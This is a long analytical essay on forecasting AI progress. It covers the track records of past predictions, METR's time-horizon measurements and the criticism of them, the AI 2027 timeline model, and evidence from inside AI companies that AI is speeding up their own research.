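Over the past two years, AI has tended to advance faster than people expected, but some older forecasts expected it too soon. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his test of imitating a person about 30% of the time. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century.

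Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. By 2012, 15 of them had failed. About a third of those they classed as expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Some people suspect that forecasters like this distance because it is near enough to make their work seem important, but far enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. A rival theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, did not fit the predictions well, since only 22% of them fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

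The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Good and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The authors agreed with her, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

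| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The preference for 10 to 25 years held in every group but the last, although the numbers are small. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose that range. The field attracts optimists, and AI Impacts suggests that predictions in general also skew early because optimistic ones are more likely to be published. In a 1970s survey, by contrast, most computer scientists didn't expect human-level AI before 2014, so the famous failed predictions may exaggerate how wrong the field was.

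Critics of AI have a mixed record too. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* describes a later study of five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. One of its lessons was that experts are generally overconfident.

Some recent forecasts have failed as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses and one hit, the Olympiad gold medal, among the forecasts it had settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

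One in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But the website collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and five is a tiny sample. Also, if a leader predicts something within six months and it takes 12, the website counts the prediction as a miss, while Todd counts it as roughly right about where AI was going. A missed deadline matters a great deal for planning next year, but much less for judging whether superintelligence is likely within decades.

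Counting hits is a poor way to judge forecasts that have no probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That would be an excellent record if the report had given each prediction about a 50% chance, but a bad one if it had given each a 90% chance.

Grades for past forecasts can also leave out the main question. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Rating a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast, because it assumes that the remaining progress will come on time.

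### From test scores to superintelligence

People who expected fast progress have, on balance, predicted AI's recent abilities more accurately than people who didn't. What this implies about superintelligence depends on whether the two sides disagreed about those abilities beforehand.

Skeptics often did expect slow progress, and those who dismissed superintelligence within decades because they thought language models would soon stop improving have lost a good part of their argument. But Ege Erdil long argued that AGI was decades away without expecting slow progress on tests, because he thinks test scores are less informative about how near AGI is. Suppose Erdil and Kokotajlo both give a 70% chance that AI will reach some score by next year. If it does, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the result favors neither.

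RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, shows how much a test can differ from a job. A score of 1 is set to match human experts, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system had scored 1.13. Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. The test has tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real researchers work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Patel has remarked that models are getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is evidence against his claim about usefulness.

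Correcting a long-range forecast for the forecaster's past errors can mislead, because those errors may not persist. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. If they have underestimated the pace of progress by half, the remaining 21 years shrink to about ten and the date moves to late 2036. But this assumes that they will make the same error for decades, and on hydrogen they erred in the other direction. They may also have corrected the error already. Todd says he had fixed his own mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, so moving his dates earlier now would correct for those mistakes twice.

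AI systems may soon supply much larger forecasting records than people can. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, including those in ForecastBench. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had given 2028 as their median date for AI to beat their ForecastBench score. Alexander mainly asks how well this skill will carry over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some event occurred first. Sarma and colleagues describe an equivalent open problem for human forecasters. They say that training and tracking people can make them much better at short-range forecasts, but that nobody has shown how to do the same for questions that take decades to resolve.

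## What trend lines and models can establish

Another way to forecast AI is to measure what it can do and extend the trend. The best-known trend is in METR's measure of task length, which it calls the time horizon. Others have used METR's published measurements to forecast when AI will take over coding and, from there, when superintelligence might follow.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled people on each task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

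An AI model then attempts each task six times. It usually does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, because the horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals.

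A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI is typically several times faster at the tasks it completes. An AI with this horizon has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

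### The latest figures

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

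The 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. It was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate where its success rate fell to 50%. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Witkin, a critic of METR's method, says METR pays $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, timing three people on one task that takes a working month costs $25,000 to $50,000, and some of them may fail the task.

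On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures are roughly consistent, since going from five hours a year earlier to a 40-hour week takes three doublings.

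AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). These results may matter more for forecasts of automated research than another doubling on coding tasks, but they are hard to turn into a trend line because a person has to score every attempt, and a finding that no design was useful doesn't show how close the models came.

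### From three hours to a month

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, requires about a 54-fold increase, or about 5.75 doublings. That would take about 40 months at one doubling every seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, or 23 months at one every four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

The 17-month difference comes entirely from the choice of which past period to extrapolate. METR warned in its original paper that the faster growth since 2024 might be a one-off gain from training models to work as agents. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend, included a scenario in which doublings slowed to one every seven months by the end of 2026. The November figures suggest the slowdown hasn't happened, but they can't show how long the faster pace will last.

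Other assumptions change the answer too. The table shows how much time each one adds.

| Change in the assumptions | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a working year, not a month | 3.6 | 25 months | 14 months |
| The AI must succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| METR's human times at the start are 5 times too long | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
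| METR's human times at the start are 18 times too long | 4.2 | 29 months | 17 months |

None of these would change a forecast from a few years to a century, because exponential growth makes up for even large errors fairly quickly. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the growth continues. If it stopped after three more doublings, the horizon would stay at 25 hours and never reach a month. METR fits an exponential rather than a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. It also points out that small differences in early data can put the ceiling of a levelling curve almost anywhere, so forecasters can't use the data so far to predict where growth will stop.

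Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily at other lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from crossing this easy range. GPT-5 was already past it in August 2025, so that range does not explain the fast growth since then.

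### Whether the graph should change anyone's mind

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark has too many flaws to support meaningful conclusions and shouldn't change anyone's view at all.

Most of the criticism concerns the human completion times. For the 97 tasks that supply most of the graph's data between a minute and several hours, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task. The participants didn't know the tasks beforehand. When METR compared some of them with its own engineers on problems from its code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast.

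Witkin also estimates that about a third of these tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Another post, *How to game the METR plot*, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range where the best models of 2025 were improving. Because there were so few tasks and their topics were public, a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

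METR did not comment before the article came out, but it had already conceded several of these points. It says its estimates of how long tasks take humans are probably too long, and that people should compare AI with a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. METR argued in its original paper that even if the times were wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI would be doing tasks that take humans days or weeks. A tenfold error would shift the trend by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the slower pace.

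That defence works if the times are all wrong by the same factor. Witkin thinks they aren't, because expertise may save proportionally more time on long tasks. Suppose a well-prepared engineer needs 30 minutes for a task that METR lists at one hour, but only two hours for one that METR lists at 16. If an AI's horizon rises from one hour to 16 by METR's times, it has doubled four times. By the engineer's times, it has risen from 30 minutes to two hours and doubled only twice, so the true doubling time is twice as long.

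*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a plausible systematic error changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data. It also couldn't measure how much time familiarity with a task would save, because the people timed were new to their tasks. METR's own re-estimate, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), used more tasks, and its horizons for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

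Witkin's evidence is a good reason not to read "five hours" as five hours of an experienced employee's work. But ignoring the graph would be justified only if its results were equally probable whether AI was improving quickly or hardly at all. Newer models complete tasks that older ones failed, and memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of this improvement. One reader of Transformer, which published the article, suggested that critics write down how far they expect the trend to carry over to other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there differ widely.

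### Six thousand ordinary tasks

The research group MIT FutureTech has tested AI on a much wider range of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), it had 41 models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience of each job scored the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use the work without edits. The models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases. They did at least as well as an average worker in about 50% of cases, and better in 27%.

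When a task was ten times as long, success fell by only about seven percentage points, whereas on METR's tasks it falls steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues compare the steep pattern to a crashing wave, because models go quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. The flatter pattern is more like a rising tide, in which performance improves on short and long tasks together.

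When the curve is flat, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is under three seconds. The second figure lies outside their data and means only that the models averaged below 80% on tasks of every length. Someone could use the same results to argue either that AI can do more than two weeks' work or that it can't do anything reliably.

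The doubling time can also mislead when quoted alone. In this study, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Yet success on a typical task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same progress. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, so a small rise in success greatly increased the task length at which AI succeeded half the time.

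Vague tasks may explain part of the gap that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found between forecasts and real work. For September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's trend and models' scores on other tests. OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work comes to about 12 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long. But if a quarter of real tasks at every length were too vague for anyone to complete, an AI that did all the others perfectly would succeed only 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon at any length. The gap is therefore good evidence that success on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones at the same reliability, but weaker evidence that AI can't do long tasks.

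Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will do most tasks in their data acceptably 88–97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress will continue, though growth in computing power may slow. Their tasks also favour AI somewhat, since they excluded those where, by GPT-4's estimate, AI would save little time. Their top score means only "better than the average worker", which is a bigger limitation for forecasts of superintelligence. METR's scale has a similar problem because it measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, so it can't include tasks that no person can complete.

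### The curve behind AI 2027

Using a trend to predict when a milestone will be reached requires a model, and the AI Futures Project published one with *AI 2027*. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, tried to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

One of their two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with the next doubling taking 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model calculated when the horizon would get there, added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and then shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up the research. It repeated this many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a spread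 of dates. (They preferred their other method, which started from a benchmark and estimated the gaps between it and real work.)

They gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and about 40% that it would grow faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. So the first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total is:

months needed for *n* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

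As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, by which time the formula gives an infinite horizon. The table shows how long the formula takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, leaving out the model's other steps and counting 167 working hours in a month.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months |
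| 5% | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% (*AI 2027*) | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the 10% curve. So a forecaster who sets a very demanding threshold because they think METR's tasks are far too easy hardly changes the date.

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal criticized this method at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The 10% figure was one of the most influential in the model, but the forecasters had entered it with no uncertainty and hadn't explained why they chose it. They had also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and found that the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

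titotal found the reasons for the faster curve weak as well. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, the true gaps between recent models are wider than the release dates suggest, and recent progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to drop that argument. Another was that the recent trend was faster than the long-run one, which could equally mean a single step up to a faster exponential. The forecasters also argued that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. titotal doubted it, partly because the internet has many more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

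A better argument for a curve that reaches infinity is that if AI ever does tasks of every length more reliably than people, its time horizon will have become infinite. But this gives no reason to think that it will happen within 45 months.

### The authors' response and revisions

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication, accepted some of the criticisms and disagreed with others. A revised version of the model treated the 10% figure as uncertain. Lifland still thought the model was the "least bad" one available, and argued that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. That is a good reason to publish a model, but the best available model may still be too inaccurate to plan around, which was titotal's main worry.

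The group later built a new model and has kept revising it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may have been right, but he based it on his impression of one product, Opus 4.6, and not on the trend.

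By August, Lifland and colleagues were writing that forecasts from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. This filtering is a standard way to learn from data, but it works only if the model's structure is roughly right. If the model leaves out something important, the runs that match may do so only because an error in another number compensates for the omission, and that error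 will also affect their forecasts. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. It also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### What a model has to disclose

titotal could find these problems because the AI Futures Project had published its code. The written description contained almost no equations, and in places it misdescribed what the code did, so a reader who had only the description couldn't have checked the forecast. Publishing the code also let people try their own assumptions. The writer of *The practical value of flawed models* had set the chance of the faster curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange it was until titotal's article appeared.

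So a forecast needs an account of which assumptions matter most, as well as code. The table of doubling times above takes a few minutes to calculate and would have shown readers that much of the forecast depended on a number nobody had justified. A spread of dates from thousands of simulations can hide this dependence, because it reflects only the uncertainty the forecasters chose to include.

A model also has to fit the past. The 10% curve, run backwards from 15 minutes, gives about nine doublings in the previous six years. That averages one every eight months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven. The curve's shape is more doubtful, because METR found that for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which, like the 10% curve, reaches infinity at a finite date. A full test would also have to include the speed-up from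 AI that the forecasters built into their model.

How closely a model must fit past data is partly a matter of judgement. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, which defends the AI 2027 model, argues that much of the dispute is about how closely each graph should match that data, and that the critic, titotal, sometimes demanded too close a match. A model can miss some old data points and still forecast well. But two curves can fit the past almost equally well and differ by years in their forecasts, so a good fit is only a minimum requirement.

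Sarma and colleagues at RAND want independent institutions to do this kind of checking routinely, as they do for climate and economic models. The checkers would attack a model's main assumptions, publish how far its results depend on them, and compare its predictions with what happens. RAND wants them to be independent of the organisations whose futures they are forecasting, and to work in several kinds of institution so that the checking doesn't depend on one funder. (RAND made a disclosure of its own: AI models did most of the drafting of its report, and people directed, checked and revised it.)

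Comparing predictions with outcomes will also require better measurements. If a model predicts a horizon of 1,000 hours for 2028, testing that prediction will require tasks that take a skilled person six months, and reliable data on how long people take to complete them.

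## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies' internal records are the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. They show how long a model took to build, how many experiments failed along the way and how much of the work AI did. Outsiders can test the finished model but can't see these records, and test scores alone can't show whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

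Most public evidence from inside AI companies comes from their own announcements. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. It also reported that its model Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, and that on a test of speeding up training code, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

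### METR at Anthropic

Later that year Anthropic let METR, which also produces the time-horizon measurements, study its internal records. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR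 neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

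The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table compares how fast scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Calculation | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
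| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of difficulty among the benchmark tasks. Other assumed distributions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

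Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If points at the top of the scale are as hard to gain as earlier ones, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if each new point takes only 60% as much improvement as an earlier one, the 19 points equal 11.4 of the old ones, and progress is only 1.14 times as fast. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard tasks for checking the top of the scale.

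METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so their scores would be a poor guide to its progress. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later increase look larger.

The figure of 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic announced the model Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. A single jump no longer fits the data because the newer internal models are also above the old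 trend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. According to METR, AI helps people do research faster but can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life"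 that this could come soon.

Anthropic's staff also estimated their own gains by responding with emoji to informal polls on Slack. They reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't mean Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. If a project takes five days of programming and five days of waiting for a training run, programming 12 times as fast cuts the total from ten days to about 5.4, which is less than twice as fast.

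There are also good reasons to doubt such answers. Anthropic had earlier published a survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if this were true, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and wanted to know how Anthropic had worded the question, how long people spent answering it and whether the company itself believed the result. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and found that the report didn't adequately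 support its conclusion.

An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools available between February and June 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger study that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would underestimate AI's effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

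### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said it was plausible that the speed-up had passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

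The public statement was accurate, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but it left readers with the wrong impression. The number two also matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks the company already has.

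Cotra may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't quite establish it. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If METR's period included a slow stretch, progress could be twice as fast as the average but less than twice as fast as the best earlier period. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

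### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

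A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree. He told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose harder research problems would have slowed progress to 80% of its old rate, but AI made researchers 25% more productive. The index would then rise at its old rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), even though AI had been a major factor. A steady trend is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion in progress but much weaker evidence that AI contributes little. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer work than the October report covered, or using looser language than the report's. The interview included no measurement that would show which explanation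 is correct.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This question is better than asking researchers how much faster AI makes them, because people can easily say they are 12 times as fast but probably think harder about which colleagues they could do without.

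### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later had doubts. His main doubt is about experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas before a company trains its main model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before.

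Tadepalli thinks AI has very likely caused some of the extra spending on computers, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computers to work with. If so, it is hard to divide credit for the speed-up between AI and the added computers. The division still matters for an intelligence explosion, because a software feedback loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips. A speed-up that needed many more chips is weak evidence that such a loop could work.

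Tadepalli also shows what the self-reports would imply. To explain METR's result mostly by AI, the earlier explainer had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, which in Greenblatt's model speeds up progress about 1.6 times. But a company that believed this should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up its best AI. The 98% fits a simple rule that making researchers some number of times faster is as useful as multiplying their headcount by the square of that number. Seven times the speed is as useful as 49 times the people, since one fast researcher avoids the duplicated work and meetings of a larger, slower group. By the same rule, the 12-fold speedup from the Slack polls would be as useful as 144 times the people, and Anthropic should be willing to lose more than 99% of its researchers to keep its best AI.

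OpenAI's answers imply a much smaller gain. A team that would give up 40% of its staff to keep the AI values it as much as having 1.67 times as many people. Taking the square root to convert headcount into working speed gives about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who work 1.3 times as fast speed up progress by only 10 to 12%.

The comparison with Anthropic isn't exact. OpenAI's researchers compared the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's staff apparently compared it with no AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The two companies may also differ. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain at Anthropic was probably higher than 1.3, but not by much.

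Together, the two corrections explain a speed-up of about 1.4 times, if experimental compute contributes a factor of 1.24 and AI labour about 1.11. This matches METR's estimate from all developers' models but is well below 1.9. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore enough if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. If it is near two, either AI contributes much more than OpenAI's survey suggests or the explanation leaves out some other factor.

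Another objection is that DeepMind caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its public models had been far behind theirs, but six months later, in November, the new Gemini models were competitive. Tadepalli doubts this could have happened if better internal AI were now decisive. This is suggestive, but a rival can catch up by spending more, and Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

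### From faster research to superintelligence

METR's assessment covers only AI research. Tadepalli observes that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually expect the delay to come after this stage, because AI will still need data from other fields. METR didn't study that later step, so even if its report is entirely correct, it gives those people no reason to change their minds about the delay.

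In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop in AI research into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if the supply of chips stays the same, and that effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in useful labour.

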